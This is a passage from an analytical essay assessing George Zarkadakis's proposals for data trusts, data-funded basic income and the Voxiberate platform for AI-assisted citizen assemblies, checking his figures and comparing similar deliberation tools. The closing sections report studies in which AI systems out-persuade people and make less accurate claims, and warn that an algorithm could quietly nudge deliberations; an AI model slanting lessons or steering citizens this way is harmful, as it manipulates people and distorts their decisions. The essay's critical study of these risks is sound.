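Zarkadakis did try the idea out. In *Data Trusts Could Be the Key to Better AI* (2020), an article for Harvard Business Review, he reports that Willis Towers Watson, his employer, had piloted a data trust with several of its clients. The pilot had three aims:

1. to find a business case and form a "minimal viable consortium", the smallest group of data suppliers and users that could make it work
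2. to decide on a legal and ethical framework for sharing the data
3. to work out what technology the group needed

For the second aim, the group's members committed to protecting individuals' privacy and producing social as well as business value. Lawyers and privacy experts helped design a framework that would comply with the European Union's data protection law, and the members agreed that an independent ethics council would have to audit the project before anyone commercialised it. For the third aim, Zarkadakis found that organisations were uncomfortable about moving sensitive data out of their own systems, so the group chose a federated design. It investigated privacy technologies and explored blockchain, a shared record that is hard to alter, as a way to log who used the data and why.

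The article disappoints on the first aim. Zarkadakis doesn't name a client or the business case the clients chose, and he gives no figures for how much data they shared, how well any model performed or what anyone paid. He says the pilot showed that a data trust can inspire creativity and attract digital talent, but consultants make similar claims about most projects. He was describing his own firm's work to potential clients, so his article is decent evidence that several companies could agree on rules and a design, but not that a data trust produces better AI or earns its members any money.

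It is also doubtful whether the pilot was a data trust in the strict sense. Hardinges points out that schemes in which each member keeps control of its own data lack an essential feature, trustees with the authority to decide. Trustees could still have that authority if the data stayed on each company's own servers, since they could decide whose algorithms may run there. But Zarkadakis doesn't explain who made that decision in the pilot, or whether the pilot had elected trustees.

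### Paying for a basic income

Zarkadakis also hopes data trusts could help fund a universal basic income, a regular payment to every citizen, whether or not they work. In *How selling our personal data can fund universal basic income* (2021), a column for Fortune, he cites research by the American Enterprise Institute on paying every American $1,350 a month by abolishing almost all welfare programmes. He rejects this because it would leave millions of the poorest people worse off. A data trust would instead charge companies for access to data and pay the fees out as dividends, which he thinks would avoid higher taxes and borrowing.

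His evidence that the data are worth enough comes from American Airlines. In 2020 the airline put up its loyalty programme, "effectively a database", as collateral for a government loan of $4.7 billion, and valuations of the programme ranged from $18 billion to $30 billion. Zarkadakis concludes that a trust with such an asset could pay "sizable annual dividends", but he doesn't divide the money by the number of people. Assume that the programme has 100 million members and that a trust pays out 5% of its value each year:

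- At $18 billion, the trust pays out $900 million a year, or $9 per member.
- At $30 billion, it pays out $1.5 billion a year, or $15 per member.

Selling the whole programme and giving the members all the proceeds would bring each of them $180 to $300, once.

In Fortune, he nevertheless predicts dividends of "thousands of dollars of income per month" from a trust that covers a whole city. His valuation there is $24 billion, which on the same assumptions gives each member $12 a year, or $1 a month, so a person would have to belong to 2,000 such trusts to receive $2,000 a month.

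Zarkadakis could reply that each person's data appear in many datasets, and that datasets become more valuable when combined. A city's trust could hold dozens of them, including health records, travel habits and environmental data. Combining data can add value, because a record of someone's asthma is more useful to researchers alongside pollution readings from the same street. But if the trust held fifty datasets, each worth as much per member as the airline's, they would bring in $50 a month per member separately, and combining them would have to multiply their value by forty to reach $2,000. He gives no evidence that combining data would add nearly that much value.

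Even $9 to $15 is probably too high. Airline loyalty programmes earn much of their money by selling miles to banks, which give them to credit card customers. A lender counts that income when valuing a programme, but someone who bought only the database wouldn't get it.

The national total also looks impossible. Paying $2,000 a month to about 260 million American adults would cost over $6 trillion a year. Zarkadakis cites a forecast that AI will add at least $13 trillion to the world economy by 2030, and dividends for American adults alone would use up nearly half of that.

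Dividing the money is also difficult. Advertisers pay more to reach people with money to spend, so if dividends depended on the value of each person's data, people who had lost their jobs would get the least. Equal shares would fix this but would give richer members a reason to take their data elsewhere. The government could stop them leaving by making the scheme compulsory, but a compulsory charge on companies that the state shares out equally is very close to the tax Zarkadakis wanted to avoid.

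His more modest 2020 claim, that data trusts could provide "at least part of the solution", still holds, though the part looks very small. In the Fortune column he also worries that people without work lose their dignity, and he finds it reassuring that "our worth also has a monetary value", but $12 a year offers little reassurance.

### Trusts from the bottom up

Sylvie Delacroix and Neil Lawrence proposed a different kind of trust in *Bottom-up data Trusts*. They observe that people who see data mainly as a question of wealth tend to say "it's our data" and ask for property rights, while people who worry about manipulation appeal to dignity and human rights. Zarkadakis's basic income proposal clearly takes the property approach. In a bottom-up trust, individuals pool the legal rights they already have over their data, such as the European rights to obtain a copy or have it deleted, and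 a trustee exercises those rights for all of them. People could choose between trusts with different policies, such as one that shares data generously with medical researchers or one that shares it with almost nobody.

In slides published by the European research consortium ERCIM, Delacroix compares these trusts to nineteenth-century land societies, whose members pooled their resources and gained the right to vote. She calls consent to data use "rarely more than 'make believe'" and suggests that data trustees could become a new profession, as doctors did. In her version, the main reward for joining is bargaining power, so a dividend of $12 would not make joining pointless.

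The difference matters most when a company and its customers disagree. In the Harvard Business Review article, the "data providers" are largely companies that already hold data about their customers, so the trustees would owe their duty to those companies. Data protection law and the ethics council would still give customers some protection, but no trustee would have to take their side. In the Atlantic Council article, the providers are citizens, and Zarkadakis suggests that trade unions, professional associations and cities could set up trusts for them. This is much closer to what Delacroix and Lawrence propose. Because he uses the same name for both arrangements, the case for a citizens' trust could easily be used to promote one that serves companies.

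Both versions have legal problems. Hardinges reports that lawyers advised the Open Data Institute that a trust cannot hold data as property under existing law, though the law professor Ben McFarlane replied that it could perhaps hold people's *rights* over data. *Data Types, Data Doubts, Data Trusts* argues that American trust law does not allow general data trusts at all. Zarkadakis would solve this by writing data property rights into law, preferably as shared ownership. Open Future's *The argument against property rights in data* (2021) objects that the special right in databases the European Union created 25 years earlier added another obstacle to using data without clearly increasing access. Delacroix and Lawrence's version needs less new law, at least in Europe, because it builds on rights that people already have.

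### Data trusts since 2020

Some organisations already do part of what Zarkadakis wants. UK Biobank has managed genetic data and samples from about 500,000 people since 2006, under directors who also have the duties of charity trustees. It supports medical research but doesn't pay its volunteers an income. Hardinges found in 2020 that most of the demand for data trusts came from high-level proposals, and that some people suspected the term had become a marketing tool. The Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental body, later published a survey of 45 practitioners and researchers. Its summary, *Creating real-world data trusts*, describes a growing community but concludes that trusts have difficulty carrying out all their functions and that the trustee's role needs further development.

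Much of the interest has since moved to the data that companies use to train AI. Chan and Bradley (2023), in *Reclaiming the digital commons*, propose a national trust that would gather text, images and code from the internet and license them to commercial developers. It would pay the royalties as a "Digital Commons Dividend" to the public and to the sectors that AI disrupts most, such as the arts. They compare this to Henry George's nineteenth-century argument that land values should be taxed because the community created them. The comparison fits language models better than Zarkadakis's airline example does, since developers trained those models largely on public writing, to which millions of people each contributed a little.

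Others prefer collective bargaining over a national body. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (2025) argues that the people who produce information should form coalitions, because otherwise AI will concentrate wealth and ruin the shared stock of information on which it depends. The recent proposal most similar to Zarkadakis's plan comes from an essay for the St. Gallen Symposium (2026), in which fiduciary data trusts would negotiate a share of the income from data and put it into pensions and long-term care. The essay rejects "penny micropayments" to individuals. Pooling the money saves the cost of sending out millions of tiny payments but doesn't increase the total.

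All of these schemes need a way to make developers pay. A company that already has a copy of the public web has little reason to buy a licence for it. RadicalxChange's *Sectoral Data Bargaining* proposes that people cooperate to produce new datasets that developers can't get elsewhere. Chan and Bradley suggest giving their trust legal backing, but someone would then have to verify that a company had trained its model only on licensed data. They acknowledge that the technical methods for this still have open problems.

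## Citizen assemblies and intelligent machines in a democracy

Zarkadakis doesn't want to leave setting the rules for sharing the money from data to elected politicians alone. The political argument of *Cyber Republic* starts from public distrust of government. According to Kirkus Reviews (2020), the book reports that more than half the people in liberal democracies are disillusioned with their political system, that 54% think their voice has no impact on political decisions, and that nearly two-thirds think their government doesn't act in their interest. Zarkadakis blames the system's design, writing that liberal democracy "abhors the direct involvement of citizens in government".

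Zarkadakis's slides, *Using AI and cryptoeconomics to facilitate citizen deliberations at scale* (2022), contrast ancient Athens with modern Washington. His captions are "Consensus is direct" and "Consensus is delegated", though "consent" is probably the better word, since neither city required everyone to agree. Athenian citizens could vote on laws and wars themselves in the Assembly, although women, slaves and foreigners were excluded. Americans vote every few years for representatives who decide on their behalf. Athens also had a council of 500 citizens, chosen by lot, that prepared the Assembly's business, and Zarkadakis's proposals resemble this council more than the Assembly.

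Zarkadakis has a personal reason for wanting more citizen participation. Kirkus reports that the book opens with the collapse of one of his businesses after the Greek government accepted austerity measures that citizens had rejected. About 61% of voters said no in the July 2015 referendum, and the government agreed to harsh terms about a week later. This is an awkward example for his case, because Greeks had been asked directly but had no way to make their creditors lend on other terms.

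Zarkadakis thinks AI could make all this worse. Automation may widen inequality, social media algorithms make polarisation profitable, and in China, he argues, big data has revived central planning alongside mass surveillance. In Kirkus's account, he suggests that an economy run by AI might do better under communism, because communist states would protect people who lost their jobs to AI. But capitalist countries can have welfare states too. *A bold vision to integrate our cyber-structures with new democratic innovations*, an otherwise admiring review, objects to the contest with China as "an unnecessary clash of civilisations", since Western companies also use data to steer people.

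### What machines would decide

Kirkus describes his alternative as a hybrid system in which local communities make some decisions and AI can make others, but doesn't specify which. His own statements suggest, roughly, that people should choose the goals and machines should help work out how to reach them. He proposes in the book that AI systems must become "less autonomous and more deeply coupled with human goals". In an interview for Cosmic Log's *How technology can keep democracy from dying* (2020), he suggested that question-answering systems such as IBM's Watson could guide citizens through complicated subjects like climate change and health care.

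Suppose a city can afford one of two flood barriers. A machine could forecast the damage each would prevent, and citizens would decide which neighbourhood to protect first. This division of labour is sensible but hard to maintain, because whoever decides what the machine measures makes part of the political choice. If it measures damage in money, for example, the barrier that protects expensive houses will look better.

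The people take part in the system through citizen assemblies, groups of citizens chosen by lot who learn about an issue, discuss it and make recommendations. McKinney reports in *Deliberative Muscles & AI* that the OECD's public database has over 700 examples. Zarkadakis came across the method in 2006 as a facilitator for Meeting of Minds, a European Union experiment in which small groups of ordinary people made recommendations on brain research. He calls the experience his "Pauline conversion". The hard part was connecting citizens with expert knowledge, and he came to think software could do that.

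Kirkus calls the book "a worthy study" and its critique "clear-minded". The review is mostly summary, though, and doesn't examine whether the assemblies would work.

### An insurance fund for delivery workers

Zarkadakis's company Voxiberate set out to automate most of the process. Its presentation for potential customers, *A platform for citizen assemblies on Web3* (2022), includes the example of a cooperative of food delivery workers. The cooperative governs itself as a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), an online organisation whose members vote on decisions and whose rules run as software on a blockchain. Some members propose putting a percentage of everyone's income into a shared life insurance fund.

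The software first selects 300 members at random. A sample of that size will almost certainly include people from any sizeable minority. A city jury of 20, another of the company's examples, is more likely to miss one. If a group makes up 5% of the city, the chance that a purely random jury has none of its members is 0.95 to the power of 20, or about 36%. Organisers therefore usually balance the draw by characteristics such as age, sex and income.

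Each of the 300 members then takes a course that an AI system adapts to what they already know, and can ask for sessions with experts. For the insurance fund, a member might need to learn what a policy costs and what it excludes.

Three hundred people can't hold one conversation, so they discuss the motion in smaller groups. Voxiberate wanted to replace the human facilitator with an algorithm that shows citizens how others "feel and think". The software puts similar comments together and combines the results from all the groups. In a funding bid, *Citizen Assemblies for Democracy*, the company said it would measure consensus separately from popularity, by comparing how people in different clusters of opinion vote on the same comment.

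An invented example shows why that matters. Say 200 of the members have families to support and 100 don't:

- "Everyone pays 3%" gets 90% of the first cluster and 15% of the second, or 195 votes.
- "Everyone pays 1%, and anyone may opt out" gets 62% and 58%, or 182 votes.

The first proposal is more popular, but the second has more consensus. The second may be worse insurance, though, because the people who expect to need it least will opt out and leave the others to pay more. Broad agreement is useful information for the cooperative, but it doesn't make a proposal good.

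The assembly votes and sends its recommendation to the whole cooperative, whose members vote to support, amend or reject it. Athens also had a group drawn by lot prepare questions for the citizens to decide.

### The blockchain and the DAOs

In this design, members log in with a digital wallet instead of a name, and the blockchain records their votes so that anyone can audit them. Once a decision passes, software on the blockchain can release the DAO's money automatically.

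That protects the count, but it can't show that the AI summarised the discussion fairly. A member with five wallets also has five chances of being selected by lot unless somebody checks identities, which reduces anonymity. And if votes are public, anyone who bribes a member can check that the member voted as agreed.

The blockchain would also carry the company's own token, Vox, which participants earn and might exchange for a museum pass or a tax discount. Paying people to attend is normal and helps those who would otherwise lose wages. But Voxiberate's *Citizen Assemblies for Democracy* also proposes using the token to "encourage citizens towards consensus and away from polarisation". This seems a serious mistake, because if people earn more by agreeing, the cooperative can learn very little from their agreement about what they think.

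Zarkadakis began with DAOs because he thought they badly needed the help. In his slides, he calls them plutocracies, since votes usually depend on how many tokens a member holds, and most members never take part. Members discuss proposals on chat services such as Discord and Telegram, which he considers unfit for the purpose. Voxiberate's *A community engagement platform for democratic Web 3.0 governance* (2022) argues that DAOs could run cooperatives and data trusts democratically if they had a proper way to deliberate. He also had a commercial reason, as the same presentation lists blockchain businesses and government technology as Voxiberate's two main markets. A DAO can also adopt a new procedure much faster than a parliament.

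However, the recommendation goes back to the DAO for a final vote. Where voting power depends on tokens, a few rich members can still reject what 300 randomly chosen members recommend. Keeping Voxiberate's promise to turn DAOs "from plutocracies to democracies" would therefore also require changing the voting rule.

### What became of Voxiberate

By June 2022 Voxiberate said it had a prototype that let facilitators set up communities and members deliberate and vote. It sought money from Project Catalyst, a fund in which the Cardano blockchain community chooses projects to support. In an early bid, the company reported talks with the City of Miami about spending the proceeds of the MiamiCoin cryptocurrency, and with a partnership of five South London boroughs about testing the prototype.

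In a later bid, Voxiberate requested $50,000 for three months' work, ending in a pilot with a Cardano project and a report on the results. By then the company said it was "already partnering with Miami City". The public listing marks the bid "not approved", with $0 received.

There seems to be no published account of an assembly run on the platform, in Miami, London or anywhere else, and the slides from September 2022 appear to be its last public record. Companies House's *FELINE QUANTA LTD* shows that the company that incubated the platform was still active and filed a routine statement in October 2024, but it doesn't mention Voxiberate. The lack of funding doesn't show that the idea was bad. The Packard Foundation's *The Change Org Charitable Foundation* (2026) records a $250,000 grant, five times what Zarkadakis had requested, for an AI tool that helps policymakers make sense of citizen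 assemblies.

### Evidence from similar systems

Voxiberate left no results, so the best evidence comes from software built by others. The strongest study of the synthesis step is *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), in which Tessler, Bakker and colleagues described Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine. More than 5,000 people in Britain took part in their experiments, considering divisive questions such as immigration and the minimum wage in small groups.

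Each group member wrote an opinion privately. A language model drafted several possible group statements, and a second model predicted how each member would rank them. The system combined the predicted rankings to choose a statement, which it showed to the group. Members then wrote criticisms, and the system revised the statement. Members preferred the system's statements to a human mediator's 56% of the time, and groups were less divided afterwards. The researchers repeated the exercise with about 200 people chosen to be representative of the British population.

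This is good evidence that AI can write an acceptable summary of a group's views. But 56% is only a modest win, and the human mediators weren't professional facilitators. The members never talked to each other, and the machine didn't check whether their opinions were based on true beliefs. So the study supports the synthesis part of Zarkadakis's idea, but not the group discussions or the lessons.

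Stanford's online deliberation platform helps more with the discussion step. People meet in small video groups, and the software manages the queue of speakers, limits their time and encourages quiet members to speak. The platform is a tool for Deliberative Polling, in which a random sample answers a questionnaire, reads balanced material, discusses it, questions experts and answers the questionnaire again. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Reimagining Democracy* says the platform's designers intend it to scale to millions of people. In its largest well-known use, in late 2022, Meta, the owner of Facebook, brought together more than 6,000 people from 32 countries to discuss bullying in virtual reality.

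That is still far more than a conventional assembly could manage, and it covers selection, learning, questions to experts and discussion. But Stanford's Deliberative Polling doesn't ask participants to agree. They give their final opinions privately, which reduces the pressure to conform. This is a good reason to doubt Zarkadakis's claim that deliberation "must lead to consensus".

Roberts (2025), in *From Citizens' Juries to Digital Platforms*, compared both systems with a citizens' jury for Birmingham's museums. Her preliminary finding is that the digital platforms are better on scale and speed but frequently struggle with trust, equity and the quality of deliberation. She had independently evaluated the jury using surveys and interviews, but she studied the platforms through a review of their design, use and outcomes, so this isn't a controlled comparison. It still bears on the facilitator's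 job, the step Zarkadakis was keenest to automate.

The newest of the three systems is Deliberation.io. Pei, Enríquez and colleagues (2025) present it in *DELIBERATION.IO* as a set of modules that organisers can combine for uses ranging from citizen panels to company decisions. It shows that much of Voxiberate's design is practical to build, but a description of a platform isn't evidence that people deliberate better on it. Its designers say AI should augment human judgement rather than replace it, and they publish all the code.

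### Advice without power

A government can ignore a citizen assembly, however well it is run. In 2019 France drew 150 citizens by lot to propose climate measures, and President Macron promised to pass their proposals on "without filter". He then rejected some, and the government weakened others. Voxiberate's assemblies would have had the same problem, since they too only make recommendations.

Many supporters think citizen assemblies should be advisory. In *Strengthening democracy through participatory and deliberative processes*, a report for the Council of Europe, Papandreou (2024) wants such processes to work "in complementarity with representative institutions". This is sensible because voters can remove a bad government but can't remove an assembly of 300 people whom nobody elected. Advice can still be very influential. An Irish assembly of 99 citizens recommended ending the country's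 near-total ban on abortion, and in 2018 about 66% of voters agreed in a referendum.

Permanent assemblies probably work better than one-off ones. DemocracyNext's *Public deliberation can’t be an afterthought in AI governance* cites Ostbelgien, the German-speaking part of Belgium, where a standing council chosen by lot contributes to regional policy. Zarkadakis wants assemblies to become a "new liberal institution" at every level of government, which is closer to Ostbelgien's model than to the French convention. Software could make a permanent assembly cheaper, but only a law or a political promise could oblige a government to respond to it.

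### Who writes the software

Voxiberate described its facilitation as "unbiased" because an algorithm would replace the human facilitator. Yet in its early bid to Catalyst, it promised an algorithm for "nudging citizen deliberations away from polarised opinion and towards consensus". Nudging people towards consensus is a bias, even if it is well meant. Suppose a minority of the delivery workers object that the insurance fund would leave them unable to pay their rent. A person who steered the group away from this objection would be facilitating badly, and an algorithm could do so in thirty groups at once without anyone noticing.

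Human facilitators have biases too, and nobody can inspect their thinking. People can inspect software if its owner allows it, which is why it matters that Pei and colleagues release theirs under an open licence. A city could run the same comments through two different systems and compare the summaries. In *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance*, Barry, Chwalisz and colleagues (2025) are also hopeful about Polis, a tool that maps where opposing groups agree, though they find that most civic technology still takes forms with little accountability.

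Open code also needs someone competent to read it. Weinberg (2026) argues in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy* that democratic institutions currently lack the capacity to govern this kind of deliberation. A council that can't check the software would have to trust its supplier, which might be a company with an interest in the result.

### A tutor that persuades

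The lessons are the most dangerous part of the design. Zarkadakis wants AI to remove the "knowledge asymmetry" between citizens and experts, but a citizen who knows little about a subject can't easily tell when a lesson is slanted. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), by Hackenburg and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations.

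An AI tutor may sway people even if it has no instructions to persuade. In an earlier set of experiments with nearly 77,000 people, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues found that models persuaded mainly by packing their answers with information, which tutors also do. Adapting the message to each person mattered much less, so the personalisation of Voxiberate's courses is not the main worry. The methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

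An assembly could protect itself by having experts from opposing sides approve the material, as good organisers already do, and by testing the AI tutor. It could give half of the 300 delivery workers one tutor and half another, then compare their support for the insurance fund. With 150 people in each group, chance alone could produce a gap of about 11 percentage points, so the test would detect only a strong slant. It would also miss any slant both tutors shared, which is quite likely if their developers trained them on much the same text.
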